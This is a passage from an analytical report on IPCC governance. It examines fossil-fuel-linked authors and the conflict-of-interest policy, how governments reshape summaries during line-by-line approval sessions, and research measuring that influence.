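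The Saudi-linked cases also differ in strength. Diego Armando Moya Pinta has worked for Aramco since 2022 and is one of 14 lead authors of the chapter on energy systems. The IPCC publicly lists him under Imperial College London, where he is an honorary research fellow, and doesn't mention Aramco. Bosmann-Delzon reported for Radio France Internationale (RFI) that Moya Pinta had not revealed the Aramco job, but the conflict-of-interest forms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether he declared it to the working group.

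Five other authors work at the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center (KAPSARC), a think tank that the Saudi government funds and the country's energy minister chairs. Its stated mission is to advance the Saudi energy sector. Zain Yamani, of a Saudi petroleum university, published a paper with two Aramco scientists while serving as an IPCC author. Hussein Hoteit, another Saudi-based professor, has a looser connection. He was finishing research on an underground carbon storage project when the IPCC appointed him. He rejects the charge and says his employer fully funded his research and IPCC work. According to the paper on that research, Aramco conceived the storage project, carried it out and gave substantial financial support. Both accounts could be true if his university paid for the research and Aramco paid for the site.

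The IPCC's efforts at regional balance may have made this concentration harder to notice. RFI reports that the IPCC considers authors' nationality but not necessarily where they work. Babiker is Sudanese and Moya Pinta Ecuadorian, so each can count toward his home region's representation even though his employer is elsewhere. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a French climate scientist, sees "selection bias" in the energy chapter, whose team of about fifteen includes Moya Pinta and three Saudi authors. Kari De Pryck, the political scientist cited above on IPCC plenaries, told The Guardian that the IPCC had never had so many Saudi-linked authors. She linked the increase to a change in Saudi diplomacy, which now promotes technologies such as carbon capture as well as resisting cuts in fossil fuel use.

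Malak Al-Nory, one of the working group's seven vice-chairs, is a senior adviser to the Saudi energy ministry and joined the Saudi delegation at UN climate talks in Bonn in June 2026. The IPCC lets government employees work on its reports, though its policy tells people who prepare a report to avoid approving the same text on a government's behalf. Negotiating in Bonn doesn't break that rule.

Al-Nory's part in reviewing authors' declarations is harder to defend. Vice-chairs help evaluate them, and the policy makes evaluators step aside only from cases about themselves. An adviser to the energy ministry can therefore evaluate the declaration of an author who works at a think tank chaired by the energy minister. The investigation did not show that Al-Nory favored any Saudi-linked author, or even that she reviewed such an author's declaration. But a rule meant to satisfy a reasonable person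 should not have left room for doubt about favoritism.

### How the IPCC answered

The IPCC told ZDF that a professional affiliation is not in itself a conflict of interest. It said the working group's Bureau had reviewed the authors and found no conflicts, and had resolved every potential conflict that authors reported without referring anyone to the committee. A spokesperson added that no individual author, institution, sector or country determines a report's conclusions, because large and diverse teams write the reports and the drafts go through several rounds of review.

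Critics set this against a finding from March 2026. National Herald says the conflict-of-interest committee found no conflicts among any of the Seventh Assessment's authors, and RFI applies the finding to all 664 of them. The committee did much less than these accounts suggest. According to its report to the plenary (IPCC (2026)), it met once, on 26 February, and reviewed the forms of 46 Bureau members. For everyone else it relied on annual reports from the bodies that had made the decisions, the Bureaus of the working groups and of the IPCC's task force on emissions inventories. The report covers everything the committee examined and found in two short paragraphs, and it mentions no review of an individual author's form.

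The claim that the Bureau resolved every potential conflict is hard to assess, because the IPCC has not explained what the Bureau did. The IPCC says that data protection law keeps it from giving details. An Aramco employee can't sell his job as he might sell shares. The Bureau may have kept such an author away from certain passages, or it may have decided that his employment was no conflict, in which case no safeguard applied. The committee's next report was due in October 2026 at a plenary in Addis Ababa. According to Réseau Bastille's *Le Giec traverse une grave crise qui menace les négociations climatiques* (2026), the chair suspended that plenary on 16 October, when governments could not agree on a publication timetable.

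Kevin Elliott, who studies research ethics at Michigan State University, thought a case like Moya Pinta's would fall under the policy. He is right under the broader definition. Tzeporah Berman, who chairs a campaign for a treaty to phase out fossil fuels, called the policy "clearly not fit for purpose". She has a cause of her own, but the procedure she criticizes is public. Her argument would be stronger if she could show that the Bureau had misapplied the rules, but confidentiality prevents that.

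### A prize for the co-chair

RFI also reported on Joy Jacqueline Pereira, a Malaysian geologist at a public university who became co-chair of the same working group in July 2023. In August 2024 she received a Merdeka Award for work on the environment. Shell, ExxonMobil and the Malaysian state oil company Petronas founded the trust that gives the award, although ExxonMobil withdrew in 2021. The heads of Petronas and of Shell in Malaysia sit on the board that chooses the winners. Past winners received 500,000 ringgit, or about €109,000. The trust would not disclose the amount of Pereira's prize, she did not respond to RFI, and the IPCC would not comment on whether she had declared the prize.

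The policy gives no clear answer on a prize like this. The award is in the past, and the rules cover past interests only if they can still affect behavior. But the form also has a question about anything in a person's background that others might perceive as affecting their independence. A large award from a trust founded by oil companies, given midway through a term as co-chair, seems an obvious thing to mention there. As a Bureau member, Pereira answers to the committee rather than her working group. In its 2026 report, the committee found all 46 forms in order, which suggests either that she declared the prize and the committee saw no problem, or that she left it out and the committee didn't notice.

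Taking the prize does not show that Pereira's views changed. In a 2020 webinar she said that everyone should want to avoid a scenario that relies heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air, because of the burden it would place on humanity, and she favored using less energy. Petronas has since obtained a license for carbon capture and storage, and critics can at least compare her working group's report with her earlier position. Even a clear shift would be hard to interpret, because researchers also change their minds when the evidence changes, and knowing who funds them doesn't show why they did. RFI, citing L'Humanité, reports that Oliver Geden, a vice-chair of the working group, moved from criticizing carbon removal to defending it. He coordinates a report on carbon removal that receives public funding and money from an investment fund with fossil fuel holdings. He declined RFI's request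 for an interview.

### Has an interested author changed a finding?

Nobody has shown that an author with a conflict of interest has shaped a report. An author's tie to an oil company is a reason to look closely at a chapter, but it doesn't prove the chapter is wrong. The report these authors are writing is unfinished, so there is no final text to check for their influence.

Industry influence would most likely show up in how the IPCC treats carbon capture and storage. The technology filters carbon dioxide out of industrial exhaust and buries it, which would let oil and gas producers keep selling for longer. Haas and Denker argue that the IPCC has overestimated the technology, and report that pilot projects have often captured only 30 to 60% of the carbon dioxide. They also quote Detlef van Vuuren of Utrecht University, who says that today's climate scenarios use less carbon capture than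 those of the early 2010s did. Babiker took part in the IPCC throughout that period. If industry authors had been steadily promoting the technology, one would expect the opposite trend, though the trend is in the scenarios and doesn't show how chapters describe them.

The size of the teams does limit what one person can do. E&E News' *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author* describes a campaign against Friederike Otto, a coordinating lead author who studies how climate change affects extreme weather. Critics accused her of bias against the fossil fuel industry. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Jakob Zscheischler, another author of her chapter, noted that the chapter's other lead authors limit any single author's influence. The same defense would apply to Babiker. Their cases differ under the policy, however, because a strong view is a bias, while a salary from a company with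 a stake in the chapter is at least a potential conflict.

The argument from team size is weaker for coordinating lead authors, who have wider responsibility, and for teams in which several members share an interest. Four authors out of fifteen can't outvote the rest, but they can do much of the drafting on the subjects they know best. Colleagues may also defer to them on those subjects, and often should. According to Entrevue's article, former IPCC officials argue that industry experts are useful for judging technologies. The panel's rules allow for them. Someone who has run a carbon storage site knows things about leaks and costs that an academic may not, just as technology-company staff on the UN AI Panel may know things about AI systems that outsiders don't.

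Once the IPCC publishes the drafts, review comments and authors' replies, researchers will be able to check properly whether the passages on carbon capture fit the literature and whether the authors dismissed reviewers' objections. They can already check Babiker's earlier chapters in the same way.

### Which changes would help most?

Critics of the policy want more openness and stricter evaluation. The IPCC's experience shows how little outsiders can check under the present rules, but not how well different rules would work, so the case for each change depends largely on reasoning about incentives.

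Publishing the declarations would be the simplest step. Data protection is a weaker obstacle than the IPCC suggests, because the policy already lets the IPCC use the information for other purposes if the person consents, and the IPCC could make consent a condition of appointment. Reporters found many of the ties in public biographies anyway. It would be more useful to publish what the Bureau decided about each tie, for example that an Aramco employee will not draft the section on carbon capture. But opponents of an author can use a published declaration to attack them, and the policy's framers worried that heavy disclosure would put people off and upset the geographical balance.

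The Bureau that chooses an author also decides whether the author has a conflict, a deeper problem that independent evaluators would address. If the Bureau finds a conflict it can't resolve, it may lose someone it wanted and have to rebalance the team. The committee is a weak check, since co-chairs sit on it and it has received no referrals. But its two legal experts come from outside the elected leadership, and they could review a random sample of authors' forms each year. The forms would stay private, so the IPCC's legal objection would be less of an obstacle, and the review would show whether the Bureaus apply the broad or the narrow definition of a conflict.

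Recusal by topic is the only one of these changes that acts directly on the text. With 14 lead authors, the energy chapter can spare one from the pages on carbon capture. He could still explain to the others how a storage project works, then leave them to judge the evidence and write the section. The policy already offers recusal as a way to resolve a conflict, so the change would mostly be to use it and record each use. Recusal is less practical for a coordinating lead author such as Babiker. Nearly everything in a chapter on climate policy bears on the demand for oil, so he would have little left to coordinate if he stayed out of all of it. The Bureau can better deal with a tie that broad when it selects authors, which is why independent evaluation should come first.

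The IPCC said in its reply to the investigation that it had no process under way to amend the policy. An amendment would need the plenary's agreement, and so in practice Saudi Arabia's. In March 2026, governments could not even agree on how to review the panel's general procedures. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya opposed a text that called those procedures robust, and the plenary postponed the review to future sessions. Under the existing policy, though, the working groups' Bureaus can already refer difficult cases to the committee and ask authors for permission to publish their declarations.

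## What happens when governments approve a summary line by line?

IPCC authors must disclose any stake they have in a report's conclusions, but the delegates who approve the summary don't have to, because their job is to represent their country's interests. The delegates spend about a week going through the draft sentence by sentence, while a group of authors judges whether each proposed change still fits the chapters. Some of those authors have become convinced that governments cut sound science for political reasons.

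### Inside the session

Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, describes an approval session from interviews with participants and her own observation. Delegations sit in alphabetical order, with observer organizations and most of the authors behind them. The co-chairs sit on a podium with those who wrote the passage under discussion, and the text appears on a screen overhead. The co-chairs plan the week in advance, deciding which topics come first, who should chair them and when to release the final draft. An early release gives governments time to prepare firm positions, but after a late one they may open the session with complaints. Governments often receive the draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session.

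The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) names the countries that spoke when governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report. An early sentence on how much greenhouse gases had warmed the planet mentioned carbon dioxide and methane in brackets. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete the brackets, and the United States wanted to keep them. New Zealand proposed writing carbon dioxide "followed by" methane, which Togo and Niger said would help countries with limited resources decide what to tackle first. The authors accepted this, but Saudi Arabia and China objected that the two gases differ in their short-term and long-term effects.

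The chair sent the question to a huddle, an informal meeting at the back of the hall or in a corridor. Its members agreed to delete the brackets and give each gas's contribution in a footnote. India then asked for the footnote to include how long each gas lasts in the atmosphere. An author said that was impossible, partly because scientists do not agree on a lifetime for carbon dioxide.

When more countries disagree, the chair sets up a contact group instead. De Pryck explains that two delegates lead it, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and that it can run for days. Hughes reports that some delegates send a photo of new wording to their capital or phone a minister for instructions. The Bulletin doesn't attribute what countries say in huddles and contact groups, so the public record is least detailed where governments settle the wording.

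A sentence passes without a vote when no delegation asks for the floor. A government that still objects can record its view in a footnote or in the meeting's report, but few want the summary to name them. At a session in Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegate Mohammad Al-Sabban kept objecting to text that others had settled in a small group his delegation had skipped. By Hughes's account, he told the lead author Ben Santer that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when faced with a footnote naming it alone.

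Authors can make threats too. In 2014 delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from that year's synthesis report. According to the philosopher John Broome, an author of the report whom De Pryck quotes, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" once the authors threatened to resign.

Countries differ greatly in how much they can do in a session. Hughes studied attendance at the approvals of five synthesis reports and found that 104 of 177 countries had sent a single delegate, who can't sit in two contact groups at once. When governments approved the Sixth Assessment's three working group summaries, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States together made 59% of the interventions the Bulletin recorded.

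This gets worse on the last nights, because sessions nearly always overrun and small delegations have flights to catch. In Interlaken, delegates worked around the clock from Friday and finished on Sunday evening, 49 hours late. Most developing-country delegates had left by then. After Brazil's delegate left on Sunday, no delegate from South America or Africa remained in the room. When China asked that day why "countries" had become "regions" in one sentence, an author replied that the authors were "as depleted as delegates" and could not remember.

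Exhaustion can lead delegates to cut the authors' text or to leave it alone. Hughes finds that persistent objections are more likely to succeed when time is short, because the chair needs an approved summary and deleting a passage ends the argument. In Interlaken, the remaining delegates informally agreed to change the wording only where essential, because it seemed unfair to alter it without the people who had left. When Denmark asked on the last day to add the years in which emissions would peak, the United States and Saudi Arabia argued for keeping what the authors had written.

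### Berlin, 2014: which countries belong together?

In April 2014, government representatives from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the Fifth Assessment's summary on cutting emissions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). At the time, governments were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and one of the hardest questions was who would have to make cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set targets only for developed countries. The draft summary instead sorted countries into four income bands. That would have separated fast-growing economies such as China from the poorest countries and made their rising emissions much easier to see.

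Governments had already shown their positions in written comments on the final draft. The IPCC published these comments, mostly without country names, and Hughes groups some of them by the side of the negotiations they support. One comment supporting developed countries called it "biased and factually incorrect" to write that those countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change, because developing countries had produced 48% of emissions between 1850 and 2010. China complained that the summary focused too much on 2000 to 2010 and neglected longer trends and emissions per person.

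These comments largely agree about how much each country emitted. The rich countries' 52% of past emissions is a bare majority when compared with the other bloc's share, but it is a very large share for the minority of people who live in rich countries.

A contact group met over three days and failed to agree. The plenary then deleted four figures and all the accompanying text, including the references to the matching analysis in the full report. The countries opposed to the income bands objected on openly political grounds, saying that policymakers would use the summary in the treaty negotiations.

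The analysis stayed in the full report, which some governments accepted reluctantly. *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014) lists twelve that recorded reservations or conditions, including India, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Malaysia and Bolivia. Authors also published the deleted figures in *Science*. A determined reader could still find the material, but it no longer had governments' line-by-line approval, and a minister who read only the summary would not know it existed.

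Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, was a coordinating lead author of the chapter on international cooperation, and governments also shortened his part of the summary. He published his complaint within weeks as *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014). Carbon Brief quotes him as surprised at how freely governments insisted on changes on "purely political, as opposed to scientific bases". In a second post, *Understanding the IPCC* (Stavins, 2014), he explained that governments deleted text because they found it inconsistent with their positions in the climate negotiations, and that they had not questioned its scientific validity.

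The working group's three co-chairs replied on 28 April that he had raised "relevant and important questions" (IPCC, *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)*, 2014). One of them, Ottmar Edenhofer, blamed the "entanglements of facts and values" that arise when science meets policy more than he blamed procedure (Potsdam Institute, *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*). Three other contributors to the debate in *Science*, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, called the grouping of countries "perhaps the single most contentious issue" in the treaty talks. Hughes, who quotes them, explains that the groups affected what each country would have to promise.

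On this view, the dispute in Berlin was about classification and fairness, which is persuasive for the income bands. No measurement can settle whether China belongs with Germany or with Chad, and the authors' four bands were as much a choice as Kyoto's two groups. Deleting them did not hide a finding that everyone would have had to accept. Governments were still steering the assessment in the sense used here, because they changed the text to protect their negotiating positions.

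The argument is less persuasive for Stavins's subject. One comment from the developing-country side was a request to delete a phrase stating that Kyoto put no direct limits on the fast-rising emissions of countries without targets. The phrase was true but awkward for the governments it described. Another comment was a proposal to refer to "the group of" such countries, because emissions had not soared in every one of them. That change would have made the sentence more accurate.

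### The 2021 leak

The IPCC has typically removed reviewers' names from the comments it publishes on its mitigation reports, so outsiders can't usually check what a particular government requested. In October 2021 someone leaked tens of thousands of comments on a draft of the next mitigation report, with the countries identified, to Unearthed, Greenpeace's newsroom. Unearthed published the leak days before a UN climate summit in Glasgow. The comments came from a review that, according to the IPCC, ran from 18 January to 14 March that year.

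Unearthed's *Leaked documents reveal the fossil fuel and meat producing countries lobbying against* (2021) reported that most of the governments' comments were constructive and aimed to improve the text. Unearthed's journalists work for Greenpeace, which campaigns against fossil fuels, so they had a strong reason to pick out the worst examples. The examples below therefore show what some governments wanted, not how governments usually behave in a review.

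An adviser to the Saudi oil minister asked the authors to cut a sentence on "actively phasing out all fossil fuels" and phrases about the need for urgent action. OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, wanted to delete the finding that limiting warming to 2°C would leave about 30% of oil, 50% of gas and 80% of coal reserves unburnable. Australia objected to a passage on how oil and coal companies had campaigned against climate policy. The passage cited several academic references, but an Australian official called it a "political viewpoint made to seem factual".

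Japan asked the authors to remove a passage on how soon coal and gas plants would have to close. It argued that the dates depend on emissions from other sectors, how heavily the plants run and whether they can capture their carbon. Japan has a stake in those dates because it burns a lot of imported coal, but they do depend on these factors. The authors could have answered the objection by stating the assumptions and keeping the dates.

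Rich countries outside the fossil fuel business also commented on what affected them. Mining Technology reports that most of Switzerland's comments were about passages on the $100 billion a year that developed countries had promised poorer ones. The Swiss environment office replied that climate finance was "not the only relevant tool".

Diets produced some of the bluntest requests. The draft said that plant-based diets could cut emissions by up to 50% compared with an average Western diet. Brazil and Argentina, which export beef and animal feed, both asked to delete that passage. Brazil argued that a plant-based diet can't be assumed to be healthy or have a low environmental impact everywhere. Argentina claimed the passage had no scientific basis, and also wanted to remove mentions of red-meat taxes and the "Meatless Monday" campaign. Uruguay, which also raises cattle, asked for the text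 to distinguish between livestock systems because some do less harm than others. Its comment was self-interested too, but it is a better model because it asked for more detail. These comments were made a year before governments approved the summary, so they don't show whether Brazil or Argentina pressed the point in the approval session or what happened to the wording there.

Australia's government called the claims of interference "categorically false", according to SBS's *Australia rejects leaked claims it lobbied to change major UN climate report*. The comments Unearthed quotes do ask for changes, so the denial is true only if asking for changes doesn't count as interference. The IPCC answered that its review was "designed to guard against lobbying – from all quarters". City A.M.'s *Countries are lobbying to change climate report ahead of COP26* quotes the climate scientist Corinne Le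 Quéré telling the BBC that authors are under "absolutely no pressure" to accept a comment the science does not support.

Le Quéré's claim holds in at least one case. The full report, published in April 2022, still included the figures of 30%, 50% and 80% that OPEC wanted to delete.

### The 2022 summary and the word "unabated"

A government whose comment is not accepted in the review can raise it again when the plenary approves the summary. The session for this report ran online from 21 March to 4 April 2022. By Hughes's count, the summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during the session, which made it the longest the IPCC had produced.

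The New Republic, a left-leaning American magazine, compared the approved summary with the full report. The full report gives the shares of fossil fuel reserves that must stay in the ground and states that meeting the 1.5°C goal would mean closing coal and gas plants 30 years ahead of schedule. The summary states that limiting warming "will leave a substantial amount of fossil fuels unburned", and the next sentence adds that carbon capture could allow their use for longer. The summary has one sentence on the obstacles to carbon capture, which the full report discusses at length.

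The word "unabated" is the clearest case. Fossil fuel use is unabated when nobody captures a substantial part of the emissions, so a call to phase out unabated coal would still allow coal plants with capture equipment. According to the magazine, the word appears only occasionally in the full report and never in its 145-page technical summary, which governments do not approve line by line, but it is prominent in the summary for policymakers. In the Bulletin's record of the session, Hughes counted seven times that Saudi Arabia asked to add the word to sentences on cutting emissions. Malak Al-Nory, now a vice-chair of the working group on mitigation, led the Saudi delegation during that assessment cycle.

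The approved text fits the Saudi requests well, but the comparison leaves out the authors' own draft of the summary. Authors also simplify and soften when they reduce nearly 3,000 pages to a few dozen, so a difference between the full report and the summary doesn't by itself show what governments changed. Hughes's count is better evidence because it links a named country to a particular word, although it doesn't show how many of the seven requests succeeded.

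Other countries besides Saudi Arabia wanted changes. An anonymous participant told The New Republic that "the extremes are the U.S., Saudi Arabia, and India". The magazine reports that the American delegation tried to remove distinctions between developed and developing countries and references to the promised $100 billion. An earlier draft included a graphic of the gap between the finance countries had pledged and what they had provided, but the final summary did not. Hughes adds that other countries with large fossil fuel interests can stay quiet and let the Saudis object. A tally of who spoke may therefore exaggerate how isolated Saudi Arabia was.

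### The 2023 synthesis

The synthesis report of March 2023 drew together everything the IPCC had published since 2018. Most of its summary reused wording that governments had already approved, yet they argued over it for a week. The Bulletin's account of the plenary gives both the text at issue and the countries involved:

| Draft text or proposal | Who wanted what | What governments approved |
|---|---|---|
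| A figure tracing the path from emissions to warming | France and 15 other countries wanted to add it; Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it | No figure in the summary |
| Emissions from existing and planned fossil fuel infrastructure would exceed the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C | Saudi Arabia wanted a qualification | The same finding, for infrastructure "without additional abatement" |
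| Solar and wind electricity "is now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions" | Denmark, Norway and Germany wanted to add it; Saudi Arabia opposed it | Keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than replacing them |
| A paragraph with the emission cuts needed for 1.5°C, in numbers | Tanzania, China, India and Saudi Arabia wanted the numbers out of the paragraph | A rewritten paragraph with the numbers in a table below it |

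The omitted figure is the clearest loss for readers. France asked for it on the first day and complained on the last day that delegates had hardly discussed it. Jim Skea, then a co-chair of the working group on mitigation, said that many authors shared the disappointment. India had offered to trade it for a figure on historical and regional emissions, which would have drawn attention to rich countries. Neither figure went into the summary, though the one France wanted remains in the longer report.

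The Saudi qualification is harder to fault. A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit before it passes a given level of warming, and a plant that captures its emissions uses less of that budget. The full mitigation report of 2022 had made the same finding on a similar condition, that existing plants keep operating as they had in the past. Germany nonetheless thought the new words came close to prescribing a policy, while the authors considered the text balanced. The revision also dropped a comparison with the carbon budget for 2°C. China opposed that deletion, though it often sided with Saudi Arabia that week.

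On renewables, the authors' compromise replaced a direct claim about prices with a vague one about systems. Denmark later got part of the original claim back by asking for wording on the affordability of renewable energy in another paragraph, using text that governments had approved in 2022. The authors agreed over the objections of Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Wording from an earlier approved summary is a strong argument in these sessions, because a government that rejects it has to explain why it accepted the same words before.

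Line-by-line approval may have made the numbers on emission cuts easier to find, because it moved them from a dense paragraph into a table. Tanzania first proposed a footnote, and China then wanted to remove the projections for 2035. After another huddle, China suggested putting all the numbers and dates from the original paragraph in a table. Germany, Denmark and others wanted to move the demand that emissions peak before 2025 into the main text, but Saudi Arabia objected.

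After the summary, delegates went through the longer report page by page. Saudi Arabia asked the authors to delete a sentence because it was no longer in the summary. An author answered that the sentence had been cut from the summary only for brevity and was still useful in the longer report. The United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Netherlands wanted to remove a figure on how much more the world must invest in cutting emissions, because governments had not approved it in 2022. China and Mexico defended it. The figure stayed, and the United States put its opposition on record.

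The Bulletin concluded that no single delegation had dominated the week. Its reporters also stressed that the authors "hold the pen", meaning that governments could choose which findings to emphasize but could not rewrite them. The table broadly supports this. None of the four changes made the summary false, though the first and third left readers with less information than France and Denmark had wanted.

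### Deletion, hedging, footnotes and additions

Deletion is the most effective way to weaken a summary, because it leaves nothing for a reader to question. It is also hard for one country to do alone. In 2023 India wanted to cut a sentence stating that carbon dioxide concentrations were higher than at any time in at least two million years, arguing that it gave policymakers nothing to act on. Nineteen countries, from Zambia to the United States, defended the sentence, and it stayed. In Berlin, by contrast, a large group of countries objected, and the text they opposed affected their obligations under a coming treaty.

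Hedging needs less support, since a qualification can often pass as a gain in accuracy. Some qualifications concern how sure the authors are. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening "very likely" in the finding that people had caused most recent warming, although IPCC authors, not governments, are supposed to judge the confidence of a finding. Other qualifications limit what a finding covers, as "unabated" does. Since even a true qualification can be a form of steering, a better test is whether the chapters give it the same prominence, which they apparently did not for "unabated" in 2022.

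Moving something to a footnote keeps it in the document but makes it easier to miss, so countries argue over what goes there. The 2023 draft included a warning in a footnote that the emissions scenarios make "no explicit assumptions about global equity". India, with Saudi support, wanted to move the warning into the main text, where it would have cast doubt on how fairly the scenarios divide the burden of cutting emissions. Germany opposed the move. Footnotes can also settle harmless disputes. Mexico got one explaining that the south of the country counts as part of a region listed as vulnerable.

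Additions attract less attention than deletions but are probably more common, since summaries grow during approval. Many help readers. In 2023, small island states and African countries got more references to losses and damages from climate change, and Brazil got a sentence on biofuels that the authors took from the 2022 summary. Other additions change the emphasis. China had a clause added to say that emissions had grown more slowly in the 2010s (1.3% a year) than in the 2000s (2.1%). Saudi Arabia wanted a mention that fluorinated gases, used in refrigeration among other things, had grown fastest. The authors agreed but added "starting from low levels in 1990", and Germany remarked that these gases still mattered very little.

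Governments also demand one addition in return for another. When Germany and France wanted the 2023 summary to explain the limits of removing carbon dioxide from the air, Saudi Arabia said it would then require similar language on the feasibility of solar and other renewables. In a related argument over the limits of carbon capture, the authors offered one sentence from the 2022 summary. Saudi Arabia insisted on the whole paragraph so that the benefits would appear as well, and as a compromise the paragraph went into a footnote.

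## How much does government involvement change what a summary says?

Participants and reporters tend to remember the worst disputes in an approval session, so individual disputes can't show how much governments usually change summaries. A few researchers have tried to measure this by comparing drafts, tracing what happened to governments' comments and recording who objected to which sentences. They found that summaries change a lot, mostly by getting longer, and that governments push hardest where they have something at stake. None of them checked whether the approved summary is still a fair account of the full report.

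### What changes between drafts

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts that governments received for review with the approved texts for all eight summaries of the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. Excluding figures and tables, the average length rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words in the fourth assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the fifth.

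Length is a poor measure of government influence, though. The 2014 summary on cutting emissions, which governments fought over in Berlin, grew by 27% even though it lost three figures (by the study's count) and most of its text on international cooperation. Mach and colleagues therefore also compared the number of words each summary lost with the number it gained. Six of the eight summaries lost between 7 and 17 words for every 100 they gained. The Berlin summary lost 33, and the 2007 summary on the impacts of climate change lost 47.

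Those two summaries also lost the most figures, and participants describe both sessions as unusually tense. The tension may have caused the deletions. But Mach and colleagues point out that the summary authors may have rewritten these drafts so heavily beforehand that delegates struggled to review them, which would have added to the tension.

The study also tracked passages that were known to be politically sensitive:

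| Passage | Words in review draft | Words in approved summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed warming (2013) | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| The apparent "hiatus" in warming (2013) | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions (2013) | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts (2014) | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Fundamental social and economic change (2014) | 163 | 153 | −6% |
| International cooperation (2014) | 677 | 233 | −66% |

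Controversy alone evidently doesn't shorten a passage. The text on cumulative emissions, the basis of the carbon budget, came out nearly twice as long after governments reviewed the 2013 summary, even though China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it. It was the last part that governments approved. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the carbon budget entered the IPCC's reports, says the chapter's authors had heard that some governments disliked the idea and had made sure they could back up every sentence in their chapter.

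How the chairs run a session may matter as much as the topic. The drafts of two 2014 summaries both had a box on the UN climate convention's goal of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. In the summary on impacts, governments discussed the box at length and approved a version a third longer. In the synthesis report, they couldn't agree, and the whole 156-word box was removed.

For the 2014 summary on impacts, Mach and colleagues also had an intermediate draft, which the summary's authors wrote after reading governments' written comments but before the session. They could therefore separate the 598 revisions that the authors made in advance from the 288 made in the session. The earlier revisions mostly made the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. Those made in the session more often added examples, made a finding more relevant to policy or adjusted its emphasis.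 About two-thirds of the revisions came before the session, but the session accounted for almost half of the growth in length.

The study's sorting of revisions by purpose calls for some caution. Christopher Field, one of its four authors, had co-chaired the working group that produced this summary, and the team relied on its own familiarity with the reasons for each revision. None of the study's 11 categories was for protecting a national interest. If a delegate asked for softer wording to help his country's treaty negotiators, the change would have counted as emphasis, balance or policy relevance, so the study can't show how often delegates made such requests.

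Field called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* In the same article, Gabriel Chan of the University of Minnesota, who had worked on the 2014 mitigation report, said the study matched his experience but lacked "one really important piece", a comparison of the summaries with the full reports. A summary can become longer and clearer but still omit the most important content of the chapters.

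### Which governments ask for changes

The IPCC published governments' comments on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary, with country names, and the political scientists Patrick Bayer and Lorenzo Crippa have studied them. This report cites three of their working papers, in versions that had not been peer reviewed, whereas Mach and colleagues published in a peer-reviewed journal.

Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, find that governments comment most on the passages that could hurt or help them at home. Countries try harder to change the text if they depend heavily on oil production, are especially vulnerable to climate change, use land in carbon-intensive ways or eat a lot of beef. Bayer and Crippa measured attempts to change the text, not whether they succeeded. They also stress that some governments are only trying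 to get local conditions into a global report.

A preliminary conference draft gives an idea of the size of the effect, though its numbers may since have changed. Bayer and Crippa (2024), in *Government Influence in Information Production of International Organizations*, paired each of the summary's 135 paragraphs with each commenting country and checked whether that country had sent at least one substantive comment on it. The chance of such a comment was 23% on average. In their fullest model, it rose by 6.1 percentage points for every additional 1% of GDP that a country earned from oil.

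That figure overstates the effect on its own, because the same model subtracts 3.4 points for every 1% of GDP from natural resources of any kind, including oil. The net effect is about 2.7 points per 1% of GDP from oil, so a country that earns a tenth of its GDP from oil would be about 27 points more likely to comment on a given paragraph than a similar country without oil.

Bayer and Crippa ran the same test on comments about form only, such as spelling and grammar, where a country's economic interests shouldn't matter. Oil income made no clear difference in the fuller models, as they had expected, but coal and gas income did. Some fossil fuel producers may therefore simply review drafts more thoroughly than others. Only about 40 governments commented at all, so a few oil exporters can have a large effect on the result.

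Written comments don't cover the approval session, which Hai studied in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, a peer-reviewed article. Hai used the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's records of six sessions between 2013 and 2022 to code which countries attacked the draft wording of a sentence and which defended it, then placed countries that usually took the same side close together on a scale. He found that the main split was among big polluters, with the United States and its allies on one side and countries such as China and India on the other, rather than between big polluters and the countries most at risk. He interprets the split as a conflict over who should bear the cost of cutting emissions.

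This suggests that better science won't end political arguments over summaries. Hai's results hint that large emitters can agree to stress the doubt while a finding is uncertain, but argue over who it makes look responsible once it is firm. He calls the evidence for this only suggestive. His data also leave out what countries say in huddles and contact groups.

### Do authors favor their own governments?

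Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, tested whether authors are more likely to act on a government's comment when they work in that country. Their research assistants compared the 2022 mitigation summary before and after the written review and recorded, for about 3,600 comments, whether the summary's authors had changed the text in response and whether they had deleted anything. The authors acted on 31% of the comments, and 8% led to a deletion.

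One American comment shows how the comparison works. The draft had a figure on renewable energy, and the United States asked why solar panels supplied only 3% of the world's electricity and onshore wind 6% when both had a capacity of about 700 gigawatts. The authors rewrote the caption to explain that wind produces about twice as much electricity as solar for the same capacity. The assistants counted this as a success for the United States. The figure drew on two chapters with 24 authors between them, three of whom (12.5%) worked at American universities.

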